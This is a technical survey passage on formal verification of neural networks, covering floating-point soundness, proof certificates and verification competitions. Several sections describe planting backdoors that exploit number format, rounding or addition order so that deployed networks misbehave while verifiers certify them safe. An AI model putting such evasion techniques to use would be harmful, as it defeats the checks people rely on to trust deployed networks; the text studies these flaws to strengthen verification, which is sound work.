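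Some verifiers don't have the second weakness. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested a range of verifiers on Zombori's network. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use some form of optimisation, still missed the backdoor. The 64-bit versions of β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ, which rely on bound propagation, detected it.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

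Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier can give misleading results even if its own arithmetic is free of errors. They call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds contain the output of the ideal network, computed in exact arithmetic. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce, given the number format, the rounding mode and the possible orders of operations. The order can change from run to run when a processor does many additions in parallel. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would still be about the ideal network.

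Outward rounding, the standard defence in reachability tools, guarantees only theoretical soundness, meaning that the bounds contain the result of exact arithmetic. Suppose a verifier working in double precision bounds the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 by adding the ones first. No step needs rounding, so both bounds equal the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2. If the deployed network adds the terms in the other order, it outputs 2⁵³, which is outside those bounds. A verifier that used the network's order would get the range from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4, which contains both results.

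If the deployed network always adds terms in one known order, a verifier that copies that order, the number format and the rounding rules is practically sound. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier would have to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the terms by size does not always give the lowest result, and they suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. Continental (2026), a car-parts manufacturer that collaborates with the group, announces in slides an algorithm that can handle changes of order.

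One study tested existing verifiers by planting backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits. Each backdoor contains a detector, a unit that adds up fixed weights. One detector computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so its output shows which format the device uses. Other detectors respond to the order of addition. The hardest one adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it. Added from left to right, the result is 512. If 2⁵³ comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. When the detector fires, the network's predictions change and its accuracy drops from 98.11% to 0.11%.

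They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, which differed in precision and in whether the verifier used a GPU. They also ran the networks with order detectors in eight ordinary software and hardware environments.

| Backdoor | Environments in which it fired | Verifier configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Whenever the format matched the trigger | 0 of 10 |
| Order 1 (many orders trigger it) | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
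| Order 2 (fewer orders) | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order 3 (very few orders) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The Order 1 backdoor shows how easily an environment can change. On the same graphics processor with the same PyTorch library, the network scored 0.11% when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% when it classified them ten at a time. The verifiers included β-CROWN, one of the methods α,β-CROWN builds on. According to Szász and colleagues, the four configurations that detected Order 2 did so by luck, since nothing in those methods guarantees detection.

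These experiments show that the verifiers do not guarantee anything about the deployed network, but not how often an ordinary network would violate its guarantee. Training is very unlikely to place a weight of 2⁵³ next to a weight of 1, and the Order 3 backdoor never fired in any environment. The result therefore matters most to someone verifying a network from an untrusted party.

The team behind PyRAT, a zonotope tool from the French research institute CEA-List, claims more than some other developers. In the 2025 competition, it stated that PyRAT maintains "floating-point soundness" and that its bounds always contain the true results. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT. Unless PyRAT also reproduces the order of operations on the target device, the claim can cover only theoretical soundness. PyRAT was still competitive, finishing third of seven in the main track with 2,092 problems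 solved, against 2,575 for α,β-CROWN. These totals do not show how much safe rounding affected its performance.

### Certifying the network that runs

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives better evidence about ordinary networks. The method uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the winning class's lead over another class can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is more than L·ε, no input within distance ε has a different label. For example, with L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 0.6, so a lead of 0.7 is enough.

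Tobler and colleagues had already built a formally verified program that makes this check with exact fractions, so it introduces no rounding errors of its own. But its proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers. L usually overestimates the network's sensitivity, so one might hope that the excess covers the network's rounding errors.

Murray tested this on Tobler's three image classifiers. A search that started from images very close to the point where the label changes found false certificates for every classifier. The distances were between about 4×10⁻⁸ and 2×10⁻⁶, whereas researchers normally certify these classifiers for distances between 0.141 and 0.3. Murray then searched at those normal distances, using unmodified test images and accepting only counterexamples with 8-bit pixel values. This search found no false certificates, although it could have missed some.

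Murray then added a million to every unit in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the combined effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes cancel, apart from a small effect on which ReLU units are active. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart. A unit whose value was 3.14 now stores 1,000,003.125, so 3.125 remains after the subtraction, and the output layer introduces further errors when it multiplies and sums these large numbers. The certifier cannot detect the change because the Lipschitz constants depend on the weights, not the added constants.

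The alteration lowered the classifier's accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%. Tobler's program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the search refuted 24 of these certificates. Similar changes to a clothing classifier and a photograph classifier led to 204 and 370 refuted certificates. This attack works in normal 32-bit execution, unlike the backdoors of Szász and colleagues, which need a special order of operations or an unexpected number format.

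Rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a larger L would not solve the problem. Murray keeps L and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs, for every input within distance ε. If rounding could reduce the lead by 0.01 at each of the two inputs in the example above, the lead would have to exceed 0.62 instead of 0.6.

The new check rejects every certificate that the searches refuted. It takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, and Murray ran it on a test set of 500,000 inputs. On most models it certifies almost as many correctly classified inputs as the real-number check. The gap is larger on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, but most of it disappears if the developers first measure the network's rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic. Murray also tried ERAN, the only other public verifier of this kind that handles networks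 of similar size. With 32-bit networks, ERAN's allowance for rounding was so large that it lost most of its certificates on most of the models, and it was more than ten times slower.

The method covers fully connected networks whose activation functions introduce no rounding, such as ReLU, so it excludes the sigmoid. It also assumes standard rounding to the nearest floating-point number. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the experiments use a separate Python certifier that has no such proof. Both were written with help from generative AI. This is less of a concern for the proof, because Rocq checks each step and Murray only had to audit the definitions, axioms and final theorems.

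### Verifying the C code

A more direct approach is to translate the network into C and verify the program. General-purpose software verifiers reason about floating-point numbers bit by bit, so the arithmetic in the proof can match the arithmetic on the device. To test how well this works, Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small verification problems in C, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer to each problem, usually because they had built the problem to have that answer or had tried every input.

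Eight established verifiers each had up to 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, a tool answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest. By our arithmetic, about one in five definite verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and giving them code for mathematical functions such as tanh helped only slightly. The researchers who ran the test all work on ESBMC, one of the eight tools, but they ran it without changes. By comparison, the 2025 neural network competition included image classifiers with millions of parameters.

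Some of the 912 problems came from the 2022 edition of that competition, and Manino and colleagues checked whether the known violations also occurred in the C version. They could not reproduce the violation in 2 of 208 problems, which suggests that rounding rarely decides the outcome on such small networks. They could not check the "safe" verdicts this way, because confirming those would take a new proof for the C program.

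### Counterexamples that failed on replay

In VNN-COMP, a correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. The organisers do not generally know the right answer, so a tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it. The organisers run the network on that input, and if the output violates the requirement, every tool that reported "safe" was wrong.

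In 2025, some of these inputs no longer caused a violation when the organisers ran them, because different hardware rounded differently. Kaulen and colleagues had not come across this problem in earlier years. They scored the competition twice, first accepting only exact violations and then accepting inputs that came within 10⁻⁶ of a violation. They used the exact scoring for the official ranking. These are the numbers of incorrect or unsupported results in the main track:

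| Tool | Exact violations only | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The more lenient rule produced more errors because each newly accepted counterexample overturned other tools' "safe" verdicts on the same problem. Each tool gained as many errors as it lost safety proofs. NeuralSAT, for example, went from 1,382 credited proofs to 1,370 and from 5 errors to 17. No tool's number of credited violations changed.

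SobolBox accounts for 382 of the 433 additional errors, and these have little to do with rounding. It samples many inputs, refines the most extreme ones, and reports "safe" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls that verdict "high-confidence but unsound".

Many of the other 51 overturned verdicts may have been correct. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1, and an output of 1.0000005 or more is a violation. The largest possible output is 1, so a tool that reports "safe" is right. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, however, x = 1 counts as a violation, and the tool loses 150 points for a valid proof. PyRAT's two errors are therefore compatible with its claim of floating-point soundness. But if an input did break the requirement on the machine where a tool found it, a "safe" verdict would be wrong for a network deployed on that machine, even if the requirement holds for the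 ideal network.

A counterexample that needs the tolerance resembles dReal's answer "delta-satisfiable", which does not contradict a proof that the original formula has no solution. The lenient scoring treated the two as contradictory. (The comparison with dReal is ours.)

The next year's rules come closer to dReal's convention. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, acknowledge that a tolerance can make a problem solvable when it has no solution. Under the new rules, the input must meet its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output with fixed versions of the software. If that output breaks the requirement without any tolerance, the counterexample overturns other tools' "safe" verdicts. If it only comes within 10⁻⁴ of breaking the requirement, the tool that found it gets full points, but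 the other tools keep their points.

This makes the scoring reproducible, but it does not establish which tool is right in a borderline case, because the organisers' reference run also uses floating point. The competition also introduced a new version of its specification language, VNN-LIB, with a strict type system. The old version gave users no way to specify the number format.

### Networks with planted counterexamples

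Comparing tools exposes an unsound proof only if at least one of them finds the violation. In the 2023 competition, no participant found a violation in a set of vision transformers that the α,β-CROWN team had contributed, and the verifier Marabou reported proving every property. Those proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) train networks with violations they know in advance. They start with artificial inputs and labels. For half of the inputs, they pick a random point within the allowed distance of the input and assign it a wrong label. They then train the network to give the wrong label at that point and the right label at the points where an attack tries to cause a mistake.

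The two goals conflict because a strong wrong answer at one point also changes the network's outputs nearby, which leads the attack to that point. Zhou and colleagues therefore stop raising the wrong label's score once it leads by a chosen margin. They also keep training on attacks from several recent rounds, because defending against only the newest attack tends to undo earlier progress. They then run a stronger attack and discard every planted point that it exposes or that did not become a violation.

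One benchmark for testing verifiers has 26 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, and 206 planted counterexamples. If a verifier reports "safe" on a problem with a planted counterexample, it is certainly wrong. Half of the inputs have no planted violation, so developers can't assume that every problem is unsafe. The benchmark revealed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, which several of the benchmark's creators also work on.

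The version in the 2025 competition omits the ordinary half. Every problem in it has a violation, as its published description states. A developer could therefore set a tool to answer "unknown" whenever it fails to find the violation, so a clean result on this version is weaker evidence of soundness.

SoundnessBench is also better suited to finding programming mistakes than rounding errors. The training aims to make the wrong label score clearly higher than the right one at each planted point, and errors in the seventh digit would not normally make a verifier miss a gap that large. Rounding would matter mainly on problems with almost no margin, where the right answer is hardest to establish in advance. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore using known answers, where they exist, as the ground truth in future competitions.

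## Proofs that a separate program can check

Planted counterexamples can expose a faulty verifier, but they cannot show that a particular "safe" verdict is right. Control verification has a standard answer to this problem. A fast program that nobody has to trust searches for a proof, and a small exact program checks it. KeYmaera X's kernel checks the invariants that Pegasus finds, Rocq checks the matrices that semidefinite solvers return, and a separate checker can confirm the steps by which dReal discarded its boxes. (Immler did without this division of labour by proving his whole integrator correct in Isabelle/HOL.)

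Neural network verification tools already back up a reported violation with an input that anyone can run, but they usually supply nothing to check when they report "safe". Kaulen and colleagues treat proofs of "safe" verdicts as a longer-term goal.

### Multipliers and proof trees

A verifier that splits on ReLU units eventually reaches cases with only linear constraints. To show that a case contains no violation, it has to show that those constraints contradict each other. Suppose they include x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2. Writing the second as −x ≤ −2 and adding the two gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false.

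In larger systems, the constraints have to be weighted before they are added. A *Farkas certificate* is a list of nonnegative multipliers, one per constraint, for which the variables cancel in the weighted sum and leave 0 ≤ c, where c is negative. Any solution of the constraints would also satisfy this false inequality, so there is no solution. By Farkas' lemma, every contradictory system of linear inequalities has such multipliers.

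One example with a ReLU is y = ReLU(x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 1, where y must stay below 0.6. The true maximum of y is 0.5. A violation would be an x in this range with y ≥ 0.6.

| Case | A violation requires | Input limit, times ½ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, y = x/2 | −x/2 ≤ −0.6 | x/2 ≤ 0.5 | 0 ≤ −0.1 |
| Inactive, y = −x/2 | x/2 ≤ −0.6 | −x/2 ≤ 0.5 | 0 ≤ −0.1 |

The two cases and their multipliers form a small *proof tree*. The root is the original question, each branching divides a unit's behavior into active and inactive, and each leaf holds a certificate. A checker has to confirm that the root matches the question, that every split includes both cases, and that the sum at each leaf is a contradiction. It never has to decide which unit to split or find any multipliers. (Linear bound propagation would settle this example without a split, but on larger networks its bounds are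 often too loose.)

The certificate at a leaf needs only one number per constraint, but the number of leaves can double with every unit the verifier splits. Some long proofs are probably unavoidable, because if every "safe" verdict had a short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, and most computer scientists doubt that they are.

### Proofs from Marabou

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates to the verifier Marabou. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that produced certificates. Marabou uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming that repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another. If Marabou records those multiples, it has a certificate when it reaches a contradiction.

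Marabou represents a network as equations, with a lower and an upper bound for every variable, so its certificates contain one multiplier per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results, and substitutes the bounds that make the left side largest. In one example, the sum is −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b = 0, where x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1 and b is at least 0. The left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so the equation has no solution within the bounds.

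Verifiers also make deductions that no combination of linear constraints can express. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) has an example in which a unit's input is −2f, where f is the output of an earlier ReLU. Since f is never negative, the unit's input is never positive and its output is always 0, so the verifier does not have to split on that unit. The proof stores this as a *lemma*, made up of multipliers that prove the bound on the input and the name of the rule that turns that bound into one on the output. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

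Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLU units each. Marabou returned "safe" on 113 of 180 questions, with proofs that had 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 each on average. The checker accepted 97 of the 113 proofs (86%) completely and rejected the multipliers at 77 leaves in the other 16. The researchers gave those leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver, which confirmed each of them in under 20 seconds. So all 113 verdicts appear to have been right, despite the mistakes in 16 of the proofs.

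Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than solving the problems. However, Isac and colleagues had switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet justify their deductions, and the 5.7% does not include the resulting slowdown. They left preprocessing on, although it produced no proofs.

The method covers piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU. It could not have caught Marabou's false proofs about vision transformers in the 2023 competition, because transformers contain operations that are not piecewise linear.

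### Making the checker trustworthy

Marabou's original checker was part of Marabou, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. It could therefore have some of the problems it was supposed to detect.

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a replacement checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. The program reads Marabou's proof from a file and rebuilds the tree with data types that allow only splits and leaves, so it cannot represent a malformed tree. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) adds a machine-checked theorem that if the checker accepts the evidence for a contradiction, the network has no violation. The theorem uses a slightly different form of Farkas' lemma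 than Marabou does, and a pen-and-paper proof shows how to convert the multipliers. Because the checker tests the converted multipliers itself, a mistake in the conversion should only cause it to reject good proofs.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that this verified checker is limited to small networks because it does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers use. The paper's own tool, also called PICID, combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a solver for formulas with only true-or-false variables. It writes its proofs in Alethe, a format designed for general SMT solvers, and an existing program called Carcara checks them in exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it has far less code than PICID. Other tools can translate Alethe proofs into Isabelle/HOL, which would reduce the trusted base further.

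More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. On one problem, PICID wrongly answered "safe", but its proof mechanism showed which steps could have caused the error, whereas an ordinary verifier would have given only the answer. PICID can identify such steps because it tests each list of multipliers before writing it down. If the test fails, it writes a *hole*, a step that it explicitly leaves unproved, which a more careful solver can then examine.

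Certificates can also speed up the search. Suppose the solver reaches a contradiction after assuming whether each of ten units is active, but the multipliers use only the assumption that unit 7 is active. Then no violation can occur with unit 7 active, and the solver can discard all such cases at once, whether or not the other nine units are active. PICID passes such facts to CaDiCaL. It first removes unnecessary lemmas with a version of the algorithm from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. Removing them shortens the proofs and usually makes the learned facts more general.

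PICID handles only ReLU networks, and its proofs do not cover the preprocessing step that turns the network file into equations. A bug in that step could lead to a valid proof about the wrong network, much like the dReach formula that did not match its model file.

### Proving a smaller network safe

One way to shorten a proof is to work with a smaller network. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose using CORA to shrink the network and Marabou to verify the smaller one. CORA merges units that have similar ranges and replaces their combined effect on the next layer with an interval. In their example, two units always output 0 and a third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11. The next layer multiplies the third unit's output by −5, so the three units contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. CORA removes them and adds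 this fixed interval to the next layer's input instead.

The smaller network's outputs then include every output of the original, so a proof that the smaller network is safe also covers the original. The complete proof combines Marabou's certificate for the smaller network with a proof that CORA's intervals are correct. To check the second proof, the checker only has to compare the weights and repeat the interval calculations. If the smaller network is too imprecise, CORA restores some of the units and the verifier tries again. Any fast verifier can do these trial runs, since only the last one needs a proof.

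Elboher and colleagues describe the method as work in progress that they have yet to implement and measure. The translation of the smaller network into Marabou's input also needs checking. At that step, their worked example gives the uncertain constant the range of the network's output, −0.05 to 0.45, instead of −0.55 to −0.45. Checking that both proofs are correct would not catch this kind of error unless the checker also confirmed that they are about the same network.

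### Proofs from branch-and-bound verifiers

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT solve much larger problems than Marabou. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, modified both tools to record their splits. The resulting proof is a list of leaves, each of which states which units are active and which are inactive. It contains no multipliers. Their program, APTPchecker, reads the weights from the original network file, builds the constraints for each leaf, and asks Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package, whether they have a solution.

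They tested it on problems that all have "safe" as the right answer. A problem counted as solved if verification, proof production and checking together took at most 1,000 seconds:

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 8 | 8 |
| Units | 64 to 3,072 | 320 to 3,920 |
| Parameters | 27,000 to 1.7 million | 41,000 to 180,000 |
| Problems | 200 | 200 |
| Solved by Marabou and its checker | 69 | 1 |
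| Solved by NeuralSAT and APTPchecker | 186 | 177 |

Marabou's slower search probably explains part of the gap, since the table compares whole pipelines. In a second test, APTPchecker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs from two configurations each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN.

The proofs are much shorter than Marabou's. In their best configurations, NeuralSAT's proofs had 95 leaves on average and α,β-CROWN's had 230. But each leaf still has hundreds of undecided units, on average 601 for NeuralSAT and 414 for α,β-CROWN. APTPchecker represents each undecided unit with a variable that must be 0 or 1, so Gurobi may have to search further cases within a single leaf. The checker therefore repeats some of the verifier's work.

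APTPchecker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for each of the verifiers. Duong and colleagues proved its algorithm correct on paper and checked the program for mistakes with a tool that explores its possible runs up to a limited depth. But the checker also relies on Gurobi, a floating-point solver that NeuralSAT uses too, so a numerical error in Gurobi could lead both the verifier and the checker to a wrong result. Zombori's backdoor exploited errors in the same kind of solver. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against such errors.

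The result helps catch bugs in the verifiers' own code, but it does not provide the exact checking that KeYmaera X and PICID are designed for.

### Why fast bound propagation is hard to certify

APTPchecker solves each leaf from scratch because its proof format does not record how the verifier bounded that leaf. In principle, linear bound propagation already computes something close to a Farkas certificate. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid linear lower bound on a ReLU unit, so a poorly chosen slope loosens the final bound without making it invalid. A verifier could store the slopes it found, and a checker could repeat the backward pass in exact arithmetic.

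The upper lines are difficult because they depend on other bounds. The line h/2 + 1 is valid if h lies between −2 and 2. If h could reach 2.1, the unit's output would be 2.1 but the line would give only 2.05. Each unit's line therefore requires a proof of that unit's range, which depends on the ranges in earlier layers. α,β-CROWN optimises these intermediate ranges together with the final bound. In a network with four layers of 1,000 ReLU units, if every lower and upper bound had its own slopes, a proof would need about 12 million slopes before the verifier split any units. The version in the 2025 competition can also tighten the ranges within individual cases, so one set of slopes may not be enough for the whole tree.

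The number of cases is another problem. If each leaf needed 4,000 numbers of 32 bits, a proof with a million leaves would take up 16 gigabytes. Verifiers are getting better at avoiding cases, and *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 96% fewer on some benchmarks. This should shorten the proofs, but the checker needs a rule for each new reason for discarding a case. It also needs rules for *cutting planes*, extra linear constraints that α,β-CROWN adds to tighten its bounds.

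Finally, these tools run mostly on graphics processors, often in 32-bit arithmetic, and the multipliers they produce do not make the variables cancel exactly.

### A margin test for multipliers

The eigenvalue test for sums of squares accepts an approximate matrix if its margin is large enough to absorb the error. We infer that the same idea works for Farkas certificates.

In the active case of the ReLU example, the correct multiplier for x ≤ 1 is 0.5. Suppose a graphics processor returns 0.5001. The weighted sum is now

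0.0001x ≤ −0.0999

and x has not cancelled. But x is at least −1, so the left side is at least −0.0001, and the contradiction remains. In general, a checker can multiply each leftover coefficient by the largest absolute value of its variable and add up the results. If the total is smaller than the margin of the contradiction, the proof is valid. Marabou's checking rule does essentially this when it inserts the variables' bounds. The rule is reliable if the checker computes the sums exactly or rounds them in the safe direction.

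As with eigenvalues, the test fails when the margin is too small. If the requirement were y < 0.50001, the multiplier 0.5001 would give 0.0001x ≤ 0.00009. Since x = 0 satisfies this inequality, the certificate would no longer prove the requirement, even though the requirement would still be true.

Small margins could be common, because a verifier usually stops on a case as soon as its bound excludes a violation. If 4,000 units each had a leftover coefficient of 10⁻⁶ and values up to 10, the contradiction would need a margin of more than 0.04. The verifier could require that margin from the start, as Roux and colleagues use padding to keep a matrix away from the boundary, but some cases would then need more splits.

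When there is no margin to absorb numerical error, proofs based on linear constraints are easier to repair than those based on sums of squares. A semidefinite program may have only irrational solutions, but a contradictory system of linear inequalities with rational coefficients always has rational multipliers that prove the contradiction. An exact solver can find them, as cvc5 presumably did for the 77 leaves that failed in the Marabou experiment.

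The test would establish safety only for the ideal network, which computes with real numbers. To cover the deployed network, the margin would also have to include that network's own rounding errors, which Murray bounds for a simpler kind of check.

### Verifying the verifier

If a verifier is small enough, one can prove the program itself correct, and then its individual results need no certificates. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls this generally intractable for neural verifiers, because developers optimise them for speed. Tobler and colleagues (2025) did it for a much simpler tool, the image classifier certifier that Murray later attacked.

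Most of the computation goes into finding the Lipschitz constant L, which depends on the most that each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, called the matrix's *spectral norm*. A common method, power iteration, repeatedly turns a vector towards the direction of greatest stretch and measures how much the matrix stretches it. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the norm is 2. Starting from (1, 1), power iteration gives about 1.58 and then 1.96. These estimates approach 2 from below, so the certifier could underestimate L and certify more than is true.

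Tobler and colleagues estimate the norm with Gram iteration. It first takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here is √5 ≈ 2.24. It then multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, computes the same quantity for the result, and takes a square root to undo the multiplication. This gives about 2.03, and a second round gives about 2.001. Stopping early is safe because the estimate is never below the true norm.

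They do all of this with exact fractions, which grow longer with every multiplication, so the method is too slow for large networks. Murray runs it in 64-bit floating point, which is orders of magnitude faster, and tracks the rounding error, with a proof that the result never falls below the true norm.

A third option is a proof about the method, such as Murray's theory in Rocq. Elboher and colleagues mention another example, a specialised language in which developers can define a verifier based on linear bounds and certify that its rules are sound. Such a proof can guarantee, for example, that a line always stays above the activation function it replaces. However, a bug in the program that applies the rules can still produce a false "safe". A Farkas check would catch the error in that verdict, because it tests the program's output.

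## Competitions and tool convergence

Few verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check, so users mostly have to judge them by their results in competitions. Developers have compared hybrid-system tools at ARCH-COMP every year since 2017 and neural network verifiers at VNN-COMP since 2020. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best neural verifiers seem to be converging on linear bound propagation, run on graphics processors. Only two tools took part in ARCH-COMP's category for linear systems in 2026. The results only partly support the conclusion that a superior method is driving out the others in both fields.

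### Ranked and unranked competitions

The organisers of ARCH-COMP do not rank tools. Developers agree on the benchmarks, keep most of them from year to year, and tune their tools for each one. They may also simplify a problem if they describe the changes. A joint report lists the running times, and an independent team reruns the submissions. According to Holzinger and Ladner (2026), *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, each team submits a Dockerfile, a recipe for rebuilding the tool with all the software it needs, so the organisers can run every tool on the same hardware. They have not yet automated this in every category. Bu (2026) also does not rank tools in the category for piecewise constant dynamics, which is close to the kind of system that HyTech handled.

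VNN-COMP began in a similar way. SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London that entered two tools in the first edition, reports that the organisers did not rank the tools and mainly wanted to standardise and share benchmarks. Later editions have a ranking, and the organisers invite sponsors to support cash prizes for the winners.

On each benchmark, a tool gets 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each incorrect one. The organisers then express its total as a percentage of the best tool's total, so every benchmark is worth up to 100 points, however many problems it contains. An incorrect answer therefore lowers a tool's score more on a small benchmark. Suppose one tool solves every problem, and a rival gets one wrong and solves the rest. With 200 problems, the rival has 1,990 − 150 = 1,840 of 2,000 points and scores 92. With ten problems, it has 90 − 150 = −60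 of 100 points and scores −60, if negative totals count in full.

Since 2024 there has been no bonus for speed, so a team gains most by covering many kinds of problem. Time still matters, because the time limits for all problems in a benchmark may total at most six hours. The 8.9-hour proof by Yang and colleagues for a quadrotor with a lidar sensor would exceed that.

Neither competition tests soundness directly. Rerunning a tool can repeat its errors, and VNN-COMP penalizes a false "safe" only if another tool finds a violation. Suppose a tool guesses "safe" whenever it cannot finish a proof, and a fraction e of these guesses is wrong. Each guess earns 10 points, or loses 150 if another tool finds a violation. If other tools expose every wrong guess, the average gain is 10(1 − e) − 150e, which is positive when e is below 1/16, or about 6%. If they expose only half, a wrong guess loses 70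 points on average, and guessing raises the average score when e is below 1/8.

The penalty works against obvious cases. SobolBox, which reports "safe" when sampling finds no violation, came last in 2025 and twelfth of 13 in 2026. But the scoring missed Marabou's false proofs about vision transformers, a problem that involved the external solver Gurobi. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, credit the rival α,β-CROWN team with discovering it.

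### Nine years of nonlinear systems

These tools have taken part in ARCH-COMP's category for nonlinear systems since 2018:

| Tool | Years | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 2018–2026 | Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes |
| CORA/SX | 2018 | CORA's basic zonotope algorithm, ported to SpaceEx |
| SymReach | 2018 | A CORA procedure, rewritten in C++ |
| C2E2 | 2018 | Simulations |
| Flow\* | 2018–2020 | Taylor models |
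| Isabelle/HOL | 2018–2020 | Runge–Kutta methods with a machine-checked proof |
| Ariadne | 2019–2026 | Taylor series with controlled rounding |
| DynIbex | 2019–2026 | Runge–Kutta methods with affine arithmetic |
| JuliaReach | 2019–2026 | Taylor models |
| Kaa | 2021–2022 | Slanted boxes |
| KeYmaera X | 2022–2026 | Theorem proving |
| Verse | 2023 | Simulations |
| PRoTECT | 2026 | Barrier certificates from SOS optimisation |

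The number of tools has stayed at five or six, but the tools themselves have changed. *Arch-comp19 category report* (Immler, Althoff and colleagues) compared six tools in 2019, only three of which had taken part the year before. Kaa was still taking part in 2022, according to *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues), and Verse took part only in 2023. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues) describes five tools, without Kaa or Verse, and all five took part again in 2025 and 2026.

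The methods have become more varied rather than converging, although the category has not grown. In 2018, three of the six tools ran versions of algorithms from CORA. Two of those three have left, and the 2026 tools include a theorem prover, a tool that searches for barrier certificates and several that compute flowpipes in quite different ways.

### What the six tools proved in 2026

Geretti and colleagues used seven benchmarks in 2026. The table gives times in seconds. An asterisk marks a run that proved something other than what the benchmark required, and a dash means the tool has no result.

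| Benchmark | Time span | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach | KeYmaera X | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a planned path | Length of the path | – | 152 | 573 | 32\* | – | – |
| Chemical reaction, third version | 40 | 594 | 310 | 6,432 | 217 | 0.2\* | – |
| Coupled oscillators | 7 | – | 571 | 1,028\* | 0.4 | 6\* | 338\* |
| Enzymes, start ±0.1 | 20 | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 | 13\* | 4.4\* |
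| Predators and prey | 3.64 | 81 | 9.6 | 21 | 1.6 | 1.7\* | – |
| Spacecraft | 200 min | – | 37 | 141 | 61 | – | – |
| Power grid after a fault | 5 | – | 299 | – | – | – | – |

JuliaReach is the fastest flowpipe tool on most of these problems, but eight of the 28 results are for different problems from the ones the benchmarks specify. In the car benchmark, disturbances may change at any moment. JuliaReach cannot model this, so it treated each disturbance as unknown but constant, which is an easier problem. On the oscillators, DynIbex considered only starting sets with one variable held at an extreme value, rather than the whole starting box.

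KeYmaera X's results range from much stronger than the benchmark requires to much weaker. For the chemical reaction, it proved the same general conservation law as in 2023. For predators and prey, it proved that each trajectory stays on a closed curve forever, but not how often the trajectory crosses the circular guard, which was part of the task. For the enzymes and the oscillators, it certified a Taylor model over a time span of only 0.1, while the full benchmarks are 200 and 70 times longer, respectively. These two proofs took 23 million and 54 million steps.

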